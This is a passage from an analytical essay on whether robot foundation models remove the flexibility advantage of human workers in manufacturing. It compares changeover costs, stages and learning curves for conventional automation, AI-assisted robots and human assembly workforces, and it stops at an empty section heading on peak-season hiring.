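# Whether foundation models remove the flexibility advantage of human labor in manufacturing

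## What does flexibility mean in a factory?

Manufacturing flexibility is the ability of a factory to change what it makes, or how much of it, without losing much time, money or quality. It is one reason people still do a lot of assembly work, because a person can move to a new product after some instruction and practice, whereas a robot has usually needed a team of engineers. Over the past four years researchers have built robot foundation models, which learn from large and varied data before anyone adapts them to a particular job. These models could make robots much quicker to redeploy. How much quicker depends on what a factory has to change when its product changes, which includes much more than the robot's movements.

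For example, a worker on a tablet assembly line might take a half-finished tablet from the conveyor, plug a thin ribbon cable from the screen into a socket on the circuit board, and press the screen into the case until the clips catch. In next year's model, the socket is a few millimeters further left, the cable is shorter, and adhesive replaces the clips. The worker needs a new instruction sheet, a colleague to show them how to handle the shorter cable, and some practice, during which they work slowly and spoil a few units. A robot doing the same job would need more changes. Its fixture, the device that holds the case in a known position, no longer fits. Its end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, has fingers made for the old plug. The tray presents the cables at the wrong angle, and every position in the program is slightly off. Both the worker and the robot would need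 a dispenser for the adhesive.

### Product flexibility and volume flexibility

David Upton, whose 1994 article underlies the Cambridge Institute for Manufacturing's *Flexibility Framework*, called a system flexible if it can respond to a change, or start one, at "little penalty" in money, time, performance or effort. All four penalties count, so a robot that takes up the new tablet overnight but then works at half its old speed still incurs a penalty in performance. The framework also splits flexibility into range (how different the products can be), uniformity (whether the system performs equally well across that range) and mobility (how easily it moves from one product to another). Managers who use it must first decide whether the system they mean is a machine, a factory floor, a firm, or a firm together with its suppliers. That choice matters a lot for robots. An arm can go anywhere within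 its reach and is in that sense extremely flexible, but the station around it, with its fixture and cable tray, may accept only one product.

Nilchiani (2003), in *Flexibility*, a review of the field, counted at least fifty terms for types of flexibility. The best-known scheme, from Sethi and Sethi (1990) in *Flexibility in manufacturing*, distinguishes eleven types on three levels, from the single machine to the whole plant. The two that matter most here are product flexibility, the ability to switch to a different product at low cost, and volume flexibility, the ability to raise or lower output at low cost. People supply both, because they can learn to make a new product, and a factory can take on temporary workers before a holiday peak and let them go afterwards. A robot that learns faster improves only product flexibility, because its owner still has to pay for it in a slack month.

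Automation can even make a factory less flexible in the variety of products it handles while making it more flexible in volume. Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1992), in *An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly*, compared 31 plants belonging to 14 electronics firms in the United States, Europe and Japan. One plant made two board models and another made 2,002. The more automated plants handled a narrower mix and took longer to bring out new boards, because plants tended to run their programmable machines on the largest batches. The researchers had expected newer, more automated plants to cope better with variety, since the machines that place components on boards were already programmable. The more automated plants did score higher on volume flexibility, measured by comparing the swing in monthly output with the cost per component and the share of boards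 needing repair. These are correlations in a small, non-random sample, and the firms that buy the most automation may be the ones with the least variety to handle. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a factory's flexibility from the specifications of its machines.

### Many products, few of each

High-mix, low-volume production means making many different products in small quantities, with frequent changeovers. Run length, the number of good units made between changeovers, is therefore short, though there is no agreed threshold for what counts as short. In *A Revolution in Manufacturing*, a manual on fast setups, the Japanese engineer Shingo classed lots of 500 units or fewer as small and lots above 5,000 as large, but admitted that the terms are vague.

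Short runs make automation more expensive per unit because the setup cost is spread over fewer products. Suppose that equipping and programming the tablet station for one model costs $50,000. That is ten cents per tablet over 500,000 tablets, but $100 per tablet over 500. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026) makes the same point about programs that check parts for defects. Mass production spreads the cost of a fixed inspection program over many identical units, while small batches keep bringing new shapes and specifications. According to *Scale up*, in which the Dutch research organization TNO presents its work for manufacturers, firms with small batches therefore often turn to people and leave their robots idle.

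In interviews for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), every company named flexibility as an important direction for robotics, and interviewees in five of the interviews linked it to high-mix, low-volume work. One manufacturer described flexible automation as the chance to bring new processes to an existing line at low cost, but added that flexibility is hard to quantify. High-mix, low-volume production is common among small and medium-sized firms, which accounted for 60 to 70 percent of manufacturing jobs in OECD countries, according to a figure from 1997.

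Electronics manufacturing has two production patterns that are easy to confuse. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated factory tasks for testing robots, uses high-mix, low-volume electronics assembly as its leading example of flexible manufacturing. A factory that makes a popular tablet, by contrast, produces a great many units of one model. It changes models perhaps once a year, but the changeover affects the whole line at once.

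### The stages of a changeover

A changeover is everything it takes to get from the last good unit of one product to steady output of the next, including work that engineers do in advance. *Understanding and Improving the Manufacturing Changeover Process in Saudi Arabian Businesses* (Alnaeem, 2015) counts a changeover as complete only when the line reaches its specified rates of production and quality, even if it has already made a good unit. *The impact of run-up in ensuring rapid changeover*, by Mileham, Culley and colleagues, divides the time into run-down, set-up and run-up, and notes that a hurried set-up often lengthens the run-up disproportionately. A factory that stops timing when the robot first moves can therefore record a faster changeover while losing more output.

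Shingo's main contribution was to distinguish internal setup, which people can do only while the machine is stopped, such as bolting in a new die, from external setup, which they can do while the machine is still making the old product, such as fetching and preheating that die. His method is to separate the two, convert as much internal setup as possible into external setup, and then streamline what remains. He insisted that inspection, transport and storage also involve setup.

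For an assembly station the work falls into seven stages.

| Stage | At the tablet station | Can it happen while the old product runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Product and process design | Designers fix where the socket sits and in what order the parts go together | Yes |
| Fixtures and end effectors | Toolmakers cut a new holder for the case; technicians fit new gripper fingers | Making them, yes; mounting them, no |
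| Part feeding | Technicians arrange trays or feeders so that each cable arrives within reach and the right way round | Partly |
| Programming or training | Engineers write the robot's motions or train a model; a trainer teaches the workers | Yes, given a spare robot, a simulation or a practice bench |
| Safety approval | A specialist checks the altered station for hazards to people nearby | The analysis, yes; the final check, no |
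| Quality approval | Inspectors measure the first units, and the customer may have to accept them | Mostly no |
| Ramp-up to full output | Staff remove faults until speed and defect rate settle | No |

Robot learning directly affects programming or training, but what it saves there depends on Shingo's distinction. If engineers used to spend two weeks programming a robot for a job, a model that learns the job in two hours saves them almost all of that work. It also avoids lost output if they did the programming on the line itself, but not if they did it on a spare robot.

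People tend to overlook product design, the first item in the table. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) cites an argument from 1985 that a product designed for manual assembly needs design changes before a factory automates it. For example, a gripper may struggle with clips that a person can easily close with a thumb. A robot with hands and senses closer to a person's would need fewer such changes, so better robots could save money on product design, separately from any savings from faster training.

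Because the stages differ so much in length, a single robot supplier can quote several different changeover times that are all consistent. The Chinese company AgiBot has put robots on a tablet line at the contract manufacturer Longcheer, where they load, unload and move tablets during quality inspection. AgiBot claims that its robots can acquire new skills within tens of minutes (IoT M2M Council, *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*). It gives 36 hours for integration into the line, the engineering work that turns a robot into a working production station (AGIBOT, 2026). An AgiBot executive told China Daily that the first workstation took about four months to go live (*Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). The tens of minutes refer to the training stage. The four months come closest to covering all seven stages, but they describe a first installation,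 when everyone was also learning how to deploy such a robot.

### Old product, new variant, new product

A factory's changeover figures vary widely depending on what it is changing over to. Switching back to a known product is easiest because the fixture is on a shelf, the program is in memory, the workers have done the job before and the approvals may still hold. Introducing a new variant, such as the tablet with a larger battery or a socket on the other side, is harder because only some of the old equipment and knowledge carries over. Introducing a new product can require all seven stages.

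Donald Gerwin, in Nilchiani's summary of his work from the 1980s and early 1990s, gave the ability to handle each of these a separate name. Mix flexibility is the ability to make several products in the same period. Modification flexibility is the ability to make small changes to a design. Changeover flexibility, in a narrower sense than above, is the ability to add products to the mix or drop them over time. In the circuit-board plants that Suarez and colleagues studied, a new board design took about twelve months on average from product definition to the first saleable batch. That figure excludes minor changes to existing boards and includes design work that no robot or assembly worker could have shortened.

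The human advantage is probably smallest when a line switches back to a known product. A conventional robot can load a stored program in moments, and if the fixture swaps quickly, the robot may be ready before a worker has refreshed their memory. The human advantage grows as the product becomes less familiar. AgiBot's executive said that further workstations took one to two weeks after the first. That is good evidence of how fast a factory can add robots for the same task, but it tells us little about what happens when the tablet changes.

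### The three contenders

Conventional automation consists of machines and robots whose motions engineers program for known parts in known positions. It is fast, precise and cheap per unit once it is running, but according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), it "turns every change of product or layout into an engineering project". Sung and colleagues write that such a project may include reprogramming, recalibration, teaching the robot its positions again, and changing the workcell, the enclosed area in which the robot operates. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) found that many industrial papers describe traditional systems as brittle under even minor process changes. Wolf and Willige, in the World Economic Forum article *Physical AI is changing manufacturing*, still expect conventional automation to keep the high-volume tasks that vary little.

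People already have general skills, and they can switch between tasks, including delicate ones, without the new gripper that a robot might need. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where one operator tended a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered the motor cables by hand and then checked the finished motors, all within a cycle of about 319 seconds. People also do most of the adjusting when a factory switches products, according to TNO, including reconfiguring the line, writing new assembly instructions and rerouting parts. A comparison of robots with human labor therefore has to count the human labor that robots require.

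The newest contender is a robot run by a foundation model. A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on varied robot, human and web data and can then adapt to many physical tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a text instruction into robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers build a VLA by taking a model that has already learned about images and language from the internet and training it further to produce actions. Earlier robot-learning researchers mostly trained a separate controller for each robot, task and environment, on far smaller datasets.

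Pretraining, the broad training that comes before any particular job, might shorten the training stage. A controller that starts from nothing has to learn from the tablet data alone what a cable looks like under different lighting, how to bring a gripper toward a small object, and what to do after a missed grasp. A pretrained model may already have learned much of this. The factory then has to teach it only what is specific to the new tablet, usually by fine-tuning (further training on data from that one task). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* suggests that if this works well enough, a reprogramming project could become a configuration step.

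How much carries over is uncertain and varies with the task. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Sung and colleagues tested five public models, which their developers had fine-tuned on household-style tasks, on simulated factory tasks that involved transferring parts between conveyors, trays and slots. None of the five completed a full task in 360 attempts each. This was a harsh test because the models had no training on the factory tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence of what they could do after fine-tuning, but it does show that a factory cannot count on skipping the training stage.

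### When the advantage would be gone

The reconfiguration cost is the full cost of one changeover: engineering, tooling, training, lost output, scrap and re-approval. Robot foundation models remove the flexibility advantage of human labor only if they lower a robot's reconfiguration cost to the human level, for the same kind of changeover and at a comparable running cost. Training the robot in an hour is not enough if toolmakers still need six weeks to make the fixture. A cheap changeover is not enough either if the robot then takes twice as long over each tablet, or if a person has to free a stuck cable every few minutes, because the factory has then moved the cost from the changeover into production.

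This condition is stricter than the one a factory owner cares about. If a robot costs less to operate than a worker costs to employ, the savings over a long enough production run will cover the robot's more expensive changeover. The owner will then buy the robot, even though people can still switch products at lower cost. High-volume factories have automated for this reason for decades, while people have kept their advantage in flexibility.

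## What does it cost to change over conventional automation?

The robot is a small part of what a factory pays to use one. In *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, Soska (2010) wrote that various studies had put the robot at around 25 percent of the total cost, and described an aerospace company whose $100,000 robot became a $400,000 system. The rest covers integration and the equipment around the arm. Soska's budgeting worksheets include the gripper, control software, safety fencing, training, manuals, installation and acceptance tests. In Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, Zane Michael, a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, gives the rule of thumb that a complete system, ready to make parts, probably costs four to six times as much as the robot.

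With ratios like these, cheaper robots do little to lower the cost of automation. Halving the price of the aerospace company's robot would cut the cost of the system by only one eighth, to $350,000. The Robot Report, in its account of *The State of Industrial Robotics*, quotes a large integrator (a company that builds robot stations for factories) as saying that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not."

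The cost of a changeover depends on how much of that other $300,000 the factory has to spend again. Fencing, foundations, power supplies and most of the training carry over to the next product. The gripper design, application software, on-site programming, acceptance tests and start-up faults may not. If the factory had to spend a sixth of the $300,000 again, the changeover would cost $50,000, the same as in the tablet example. The fraction would be higher for a product that differed a lot from the old one, and close to zero for one that fitted the existing gripper and fixture.

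Some systems need much less equipment around the robot. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks in which parts press against each other, estimated a total cost of about $60,000 for a system with a $30,000 robot, gripper and controller included. That is twice the price of the robot, compared with four times in Soska's example. The setup needed no vision system, custom tooling or cell integration, which the study notes full industrial installations typically require. The estimate is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a typical price, but it suggests that a robot that can work without special surroundings saves money on equipment and integration as well as programming.

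### Four kinds of conventional automation

How much a factory has to redo also depends on its type of automation. The durations in this table are rough, because most come from suppliers and cover only part of a changeover.

| Type of automation | Return to a known product | New product | What usually takes longest with a new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine, built for one product or a narrow family of products | A swap of tooling, if the designers allowed for one | A rebuilt machine or a new one | Process design and toolmaking |
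| Programmed robot cell, where an industrial arm repeats motions that engineers have taught it, usually behind a fence | Minutes to change the tool and load the program, then checks | Weeks, sometimes months | Programming and fixtures |
| Collaborative robot, a lighter arm designed to work near people | Minutes to change the tool and load the program, then checks | Days for simple handling jobs, probably longer for assembly | End effectors and fault-finding |
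| Flexible manufacturing system, a group of computer-controlled machine tools with automatic transport between them | Automatic, if the fixtures and tools are in place | New programs, fixtures and cutting tools | Programming and fixtures |

A dedicated machine for the tablet might be a press, shaped to fit the case, that closes all the clips in one stroke. It would be faster than any worker but useless for a case that closes with adhesive. Replacing dedicated equipment has no typical price, because the equipment ranges from bench presses to lines that weld car bodies. The owner may also lose money on idle capacity, because a line tied to one slow-selling product cannot make another. In IndustryWeek's *Rigid To Flexible Automation*, Jay Baron of the Center for Automotive Research said that it is hard for car plants to make a profit below 80 to 90 percent utilization. Baron said flexible systems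 used to cost too much, until capable robots became cheap enough for body assembly.

A programmed robot cell can go back to a known product quickly. Geoff Dawson of the robot maker FANUC America said in Automation World's *Why Manufacturers Are Demanding Smarter, More Adaptable Industrial Robots* (2026) that most modern cells can switch tools in a few minutes, depending on the tooling and how much calibration it needs. This vendor estimate covers only the tool change. The factory may also have to change the fixture and part trays, and someone has to check the first units.

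Changing over to a new product takes much longer. Stefan Nusser, chief product and commercial officer at Alphabet's robotics software company Intrinsic, told Robotics & Automation News that traditional automation takes weeks to set up, even for a job that may run only briefly. NVIDIA's *Robot Retasking in High-Mix Manufacturing with Workr* puts the programming, calibration and fixture design for each new part or cell layout at weeks or even months. Both companies sell an alternative, so they have reason to emphasize the worst cases. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) gives a figure of four to eight weeks to reconfigure, program and validate a line for each new phone model. The paper uses this figure to justify a parameter in an economic model, so it is better treated as an estimate than as a measurement. It also covers a whole line, on which many cells change at once.

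Collaborative robots have shortened setup for simple jobs. Designed Mouldings, an Australian maker of plastic caps and seals, told Automation World that it took only days to install and program a robot system that it can move between tasks. The company expected the system to pay for itself in six months if the robot had a constant stream of jobs. The same article describes a machine that stacks boxes on pallets. Users reconfigure it by moving boxes around on a screen, without writing code. One customer has used it to stack 10 million packages over more than three years, with frequent product changes.

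Boxes are easy to handle, however, because they are stiff and flat-sided, and an error of a few millimeters rarely matters. The same error at the tablet station would leave the cable outside its socket. Robots that are easy to program also still need engineers. ABI Research's *Universal Robots Struggles to Find System Integrators to Support Growth* describes the support that collaborative robots need as vast, and says that an engineer who fixes their faults has to know a lot about both the product and its software.

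### Programmable machines, few products

Flexible manufacturing systems, most of which cut metal parts, were the most ambitious attempt to make programmed machines handle a variety of products. A central computer sends each part to a machine and loads the right program, so in principle the system can switch products without stopping. Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, analyzed a database of 799 systems in 26 countries and found that average costs ranged from about $3.5 million in France and Britain to $11.7 million in the United States.

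In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared how American and Japanese companies used these systems. As Suarez and colleagues summarize it, American companies tended to run them on large batches, while Japanese companies used them more flexibly. Both used the same kind of technology, so the technology alone cannot have determined how much flexibility they got. Even when a system is easy to reprogram, somebody has to write the program and make the fixture for each additional part, and a manager has to decide that the part is worth the effort.

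Tchijov's larger sample does not show the same gap in variety. The average number of products per system was almost identical in the five main Western user countries (a group that included Japan), ranging from 172 in France to 182 in West Germany. Japanese systems did run the smallest batches, averaging 104 units, followed by American systems at 128, British at 166 and West German at 181. American companies installed most of their systems after 1982 and may have learned to use them better, or the two samples may have contained different kinds of factory. A count of products also does not measure how much the products differ, so I would not rely much on the contrast between the two countries. The American systems did, however, cost one and a half times as much as the Japanese ones for about the same number of products. Tchijov attributed part of the difference to the aerospace industry, which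 bought very sophisticated systems, and part to American companies buying complete systems from suppliers, while many European and Japanese users developed some of the elements themselves.

In the circuit-board plants that Suarez and colleagues studied in the early 1990s, the more automated plants handled less variety, which fits Jaikumar's account of American practice. Greater variety was often associated with factors unrelated to the machines. Plants handled a broader mix, and brought out new boards faster, when more of their workers took part in problem-solving groups and when their designers reused components across board models. Reuse lowers the cost of changeovers because the machines need no new program for a component they have already handled.

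Tesla's trouble with the Model 3 was different, because the factory was launching one car rather than switching between products. The company had assumed that a highly automated factory, with robots even in final assembly, would lower production costs (Gardner Business Media, *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*). It aimed to make 5,000 cars a week in 2018, but by April it had not reached half that number (IMD, *Tesla's problem*). That month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the robots had slowed production and that the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it did not work (Live Science, *Elon Musk Says 'Humans Are Underrated'*). Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and turned back to human workers (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

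A single car made in large numbers should be an ideal case for conventional automation, so Tesla's experience is good evidence that ramp-up can be the most expensive stage. It is weaker evidence about robots in particular, because Musk also said that Tesla had put too much new technology into the car at once. When a factory changes the product, the process and the transport system together, engineers will struggle to tell which one is causing a stoppage. Robots have since become better at finding parts that are slightly out of place and at correcting their own movements, which would help with some faults at individual stations but would do little for a badly designed conveyor network.

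Rising wages pushed the electronics manufacturer Fideltronik to automate, but it makes many products in small quantities. Piotr Owczarek, who speaks for the company and its robotics affiliate AIRob, says in Evertiq's *From rigidity to agility* that in the early days "we were replacing one or two operators with one robot and two engineers". Engineers generally earn more than operators, so the company's labor costs at such a station probably rose.

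Fideltronik then began building automation around processes that many products share, such as placing components on a circuit board, instead of around a single product. Ordinary process engineers can configure the standard blocks that make up its cells, and staff can wheel the cells to another line when demand shifts. Cameras find components in any position, so the company does not need a precise feeder for each one. Owczarek says the design suits products made in quantities of hundreds to tens of thousands a year. Adding a product to a related system that inspects finished boards takes five to 15 minutes once the equipment is on the shop floor.

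Owczarek is promoting these cells, and the account of their success contains no figures for output, defects or cost. The admission about the two engineers is more convincing, because a vendor gains little by inventing it. Owczarek also admits in Evertiq's *Modular robotics* that when someone installs a modular cell in a running line, "if you move anything, you need to rebuild all the positions from the beginning," including those of robots and testers. Moving a cell can save a factory from buying a second one, but it can still require a good deal of calibration.

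### Using AI to prepare programmed robots

Fideltronik's cameras are part of a wider effort to keep using programmed robots but remove most of the programming. According to AMT's *AI-Enabled Robotics for High-Mix Manufacturing* (2026), a report on a talk by Simon Lapeyry of Intrinsic, the shortage of skilled robot programmers is a key bottleneck, and the proportion of machine tools with integrated robots has stagnated. Lapeyry proposes a remedy with four elements, each of which takes over a job that an engineer or a fixture used to do.

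The first is perception. Conventional robots need a fixture because they go to a fixed point whether or not the part is there. With a camera, vision software can instead work out the part's pose, which is three numbers for position and three for rotation. The program then makes the same movements relative to that pose. Until recently, engineers had to train the vision software on many images of each new part. A pretrained model such as NVIDIA's FoundationPose has already learned to match three-dimensional shapes in general to camera images, so the factory only has to give it the new part's shape from a design file or a scan.

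Once the robot has located the part, it needs to know where to grip it and what path to follow. Grasp-planning software compares the shapes of the part and the gripper to find a secure hold, which an engineer would previously have marked by hand. Motion-planning software finds a route that avoids collisions, replacing the waypoints an engineer would have entered one at a time. Sensors guide the last few millimeters of the insertion, so a socket slightly out of place does not stop the line. At the tablet station, locating the case this way might remove the need for a holder, and grasp and motion planning would remove most of the programming. Guided insertion would shorten the ramp-up, when engineers would otherwise correct positions by trial and error.

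The most specific figure is for Workr, a company that combines several of these methods. NVIDIA, whose processors and software Workr uses, says that an operator can give a robot a new picking job in under five minutes, instead of weeks. The operator puts the new part in a scanning area, where the robot records its shape, then moves the robot to the bin of parts and on to where the parts should go. The operator then sets down one example in the right position and presses a button marked "Learn," and the software completes the setup.

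In Workr's vision software, the models that measure depth and estimate pose need no adjustment for a new cell, but a third model, which separates overlapping parts in the image, needs some training on each new part. Workr trains it on artificial images from a simulated copy of the cell, so people don't have to photograph and label thousands of real ones. When a new cell goes into service, the operator taps on any parts the software misses during the robot's trial run, and an improved model is ready minutes later.

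The five-minute figure comes from a vendor, and comparing it with weeks exaggerates the saving. The weeks include calibration and fixture design, while the five minutes assume a working cell that is already calibrated and has a gripper that can hold the new part. The figure is also for picking parts from a bin and putting them down, which is easier than assembly, and it measures how soon the robot starts work, not how often it then drops something. A shop that loads many different metal blanks into the same machine could still save a lot of time, because nearly all of its changeovers are of this kind.

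Intrinsic, which is working with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, argues that reusable automation saves money but gives no measured saving. Nusser says in the interview that a company can spread the cost of reusable automation over the life of the hardware, which can be seven to 10 years, instead of having to recover it from one product. For example, a $400,000 system that serves one product for two years and is then scrapped would cost $200,000 a year. If the factory instead kept it for eight years and paid $50,000 for each of three changeovers, the cost would fall to about $69,000 a year. The saving depends on the system being reusable three times, and Nusser concedes that the AI is not yet completely reliable. Nusser says the last few percentage points of reliability matter enormously in manufacturing because stoppages and quality problems arise in rare cases.

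Much planning research starts from design files the manufacturer already has. *Leveraging Two Robotic Arms for Tight Assembly Performance Gains* (2026) describes a method that turns computer models of the parts into motion plans for two arms working together on a tight fit. The study covers one complete assembly operation, not the full sequence for a product. *Simulation-based planning of Motion Sequences for Automated Procedure Optimization* (2025) covers more of that sequence. An engineer supplies a chart of which steps must come before which and assigns a robot to each one. The software then breaks the steps into operations and proposes initial motions for a cell with several robots.

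Simulation lets engineers do setup work while production continues, which in Shingo's terms turns internal setup into external setup. A factory may therefore lose much less output, even if its engineers spend just as many hours on the changeover. If the simulated cell differs from the real one, however, the engineers will find the remaining errors during ramp-up, when each hour costs more.

Language models can also write the robot's program. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, built a system for ABB robots, which have their own programming language. A user describes the task in ordinary words. The system finds relevant passages in the technical documentation and templates from earlier production programs, and the language model uses them to write the code. The system then runs the code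 in ABB's simulator and passes any errors back to the model for another attempt. This automates much of a programmer's desk work. The researchers tested the system with 30 documentation queries, some checks of the generated code, and case studies of picking and placing parts in a simulated robot cell. They conclude that it reduces expert setup and final supervision but eliminates neither. Tests like these can show that the method works, but not how many days a real factory would save.

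Industrial code is also less familiar to language models than ordinary software. Fares (2026), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, points out that most research concerns widely used languages such as Python, while factories use specialized languages that rarely appear outside proprietary projects. *IMR-LLM* (2026), which deals with cells containing several robots, warns that earlier methods may write code that suits indoor environments but does not meet industrial constraints. The unfamiliar languages are probably a smaller obstacle than missing information about the factory floor. A model can look up the rules of a language, as it does in the system for ABB robots, but someone has to enter, or sensors have to detect, that a technician moved the cable tray or that a new batch of cables is stiffer than the last.

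### Competing with a moving baseline

Robots that learn are therefore competing with programmed robots that are also getting easier to change over. Suppose toolmakers need four weeks to make the new fixture and gripper fingers for the tablet station, and engineers then need two weeks to program the robot, for a total of 30 working days. A robot that learned the job in one day would cut the total to 21 days. But if planning software and a language model reduced the programming to two days, the conventional robot would be ready in 22 days, and learning would save one day instead of nine.

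The same is true of fixtures. If a camera can find a loose tablet case, neither kind of robot may need a new holder, which would save both of them most of the four weeks. A supplier that compares its learning robot with one that an engineer programs point by point is therefore taking credit for savings the factory could get in other ways. It would be fairer to compare the learning robot with the best programmed robot the same factory could buy in the same year.

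Programmed robots improve most where engineers can describe the task in advance. Planning software can work out how to hold a rigid part from its shape, but a ribbon cable bends as soon as the robot touches it, in ways that a design file does not specify. Nusser names cable handling and connector insertion among the electronics tasks that are hard to automate reliably. A model that learns from examples does not need an engineer to write down how the cable behaves, so it could improve most on planning software in tasks like these. A factory that only moves rigid parts between trays has much less reason to pay for such a model.

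The two approaches also overlap. Workr's robot follows a planned path but relies on pretrained models to find the parts it handles. A factory could use a planner to carry the tablet case and a learned controller to plug in the cable. Workers could then lose some of their flexibility advantage even at a station where a VLA does at most a few seconds of the work.

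## How quickly can a human workforce change over?

A worker who has never seen the new tablet can usually plug in its ribbon cable after watching a colleague do it once or twice. They already know how to pick up something thin without creasing it, and they can feel whether the plug has gone in or is only resting on the socket. If the cable is upside down in the tray, they turn it over. If they have to press the screen until it is flush, they know what flush looks like, and they may notice a scratch on the glass without being asked to look for one. The factory doesn't have to pay to teach these skills at a changeover, because people learned them in childhood or in earlier jobs.

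Large electronics factories rely on some of these abilities more than others. *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover* (Moon, Bergemann and colleagues, 2019) covers the final assembly of a smartphone at a Chinese contract manufacturer between September 2014 and June 2015, using records on 52,214 workers. Each line had more than sixty types of station, and the task at each took 20 to 30 seconds. Workers then placed the phone in a test fixture, which signaled a pass or a fail. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) points out that the factory therefore did not need workers who could judge quality themselves. A small shop that cannot afford sixty test fixtures for every product probably relies much more on its workers to judge quality by eye.

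### From the first day to full speed

New assembly workers at that plant spent two or three of their first seven days in training. Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou, the largest iPhone factory, seems to give less training. The campaign group China Labor Watch sent investigators to work there in 2025. According to its report, *Apple’s Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025), new workers got one day of training, about eight hours, mostly videos about safety and factory rules. Supervisors then had them sign for two more days of training that never took place. New workers typically needed more than a week to meet their production targets.

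These figures are for people new to the factory. Someone who moves from last year's phone to this year's already knows the pace, the rules and the test equipment, so they should need less time, although neither source measured how much less.

Inexperienced workers also cause more failed tests. On the lines that Moon and colleagues studied, each phone had to pass tests at about sixty stations in a row. Each station passed roughly 98 percent of phones the first time, so only 31.7 percent of phones passed every test at the first try. Most of the others passed a retest, and the final yield averaged 93.4 percent. The researchers estimated that the first-try rate would be about 32 percent on a typical line with no new hires, 24 percent if new hires made up 9 percent of the staff, and 15 percent if they made up a quarter. Newcomers often mishandled the test fixtures, so many of these failures wasted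 time but not a phone. Managers could recover some of the loss by slowing the line. Cutting the pace from 231 to 182 phones an hour raised the first-try rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points.

When the product changes, even experienced workers are new to it, and improvement can go on for months. In the reliability study, Moon and colleagues estimated that the share of devices that later needed repair or replacement fell by 0.7 to 0.8 percent a week as the firm gained experience. Over the study's 40 weeks, that would add up to a drop of about a quarter. Some of that drop came from engineers improving the process, so it doesn't measure how long workers take to learn the manual work.

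### Learning curves and short runs

The usual formula for this kind of improvement is Wright's learning curve. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright described how the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time total output doubled. For a single task, the formula is

T(n) = T(1) · n^b, with b = log2(learning rate)

where T(1) is the time for the first unit and T(n) is the time for the nth. The learning rate is the fraction of the time that remains after each doubling, so a lower rate means faster learning. Suppose the first tablet takes 100 seconds and the learning rate is 80 percent, which makes b about −0.32. The second tablet then takes 80 seconds and the fourth takes 64. The 128th comes after seven doublings and takes 100 × 0.8^7, or about 21 seconds.

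A factory pays for the whole run, including the slow units at the beginning, so the average matters more than the final speed.

| Run length (units) | Time for the last unit (seconds) | Average time per unit (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 63 |
| 20 | 38 | 52 |
| 128 | 21 | 30 |
| 500 | 14 | 20 |

People can start on a new product almost at once, but they work slowly at first. In a run of ten, each tablet takes about three times as much labor as in a run of 500. Workers in high-mix, low-volume production spend much of their time working at this slower pace because the product changes before they reach full speed.

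The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. At 80 percent, a worker who starts at 100 seconds per unit reaches 25 seconds after about 75 units, or 45 minutes of work. At 90 percent, the same worker needs about 9,100 units and 75 hours. The slower rate is closer to the experience of new workers at Zhengzhou, but the 100-second starting point is invented, so the match is weak evidence. The formula also has no lower limit, so at 80 percent the millionth tablet would take just over one second. In real tasks, times level off much earlier, at the speed of a person's hands or of the machine that dispenses the glue.

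People also forget between runs. They usually lose more speed after a longer break, but relearn the job faster than they first learned it. Suppose the worker makes 20 tablets, does something else for two months and then makes 20 more. If they forget nothing, the second batch takes an average of 34 seconds per tablet. If they come back with the speed they had after ten tablets, the average is 39 seconds. If they have quit and a beginner takes over, the average is 52 seconds, the same as for the first batch.

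The last case is very common in large electronics factories. On the lines that Moon and colleagues studied, an average of 6.4 percent of workers quit each week, an annual rate of more than 300 percent. If everyone had been equally likely to leave, only about 18 percent of the workers on a line would have remained after six months. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because recent recruits tend to leave soonest. The turnover figures exclude 4,069 people who quit before finishing their first week.

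Many workers waited for their pay before they left. Weekly quits averaged 2.9 percent just before the week of payday and about 9 percent just after it. In the reliability study, Moon and colleagues followed nearly 50 million devices, all of which had passed the factory's tests, for at least four years. Devices built just after payday were 10.2 percent more likely to need repair or replacement than those built just before. A weaker form of this pattern appeared in other weeks when more people than usual quit a line, so something else about payday is unlikely to have caused it.

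When workers left a production line, replacing them with equally experienced workers from elsewhere did not restore its yield. Moon and colleagues conclude that some of the lost knowledge was about how to work with particular coworkers. A factory loses much of what a team has learned when its members leave, but it keeps a robot's program after the engineer who wrote it leaves.

Earlier research suggested that turnover was less harmful. A study of American wartime shipyards, which Moon and colleagues cite, found no evidence that it hurt output, perhaps because the jobs were standardized and needed little skill. Ford had 370 percent turnover in 1913, and two economists later judged that it was probably not very costly because the work was so menial. Moon and colleagues argue that turnover does more harm when a factory must adjust output weekly to uncertain demand, as phone makers do.

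They estimate that the wasted material cost $178 million or more over the life of the phone. The phone sold over 200 million units, so that estimate comes to less than 90 cents each, which may help explain why the manufacturer tolerated the waste. Their simulations nevertheless suggest that a well-chosen pay rise would have cut variable production costs, including wages, by up to 21 percent. If so, much of the cost of constant retraining comes from how factories employ people, and a robot supplier should compare its product with a better-paid, more stable workforce as well as with the factory's current one.

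### Hiring for the peak season

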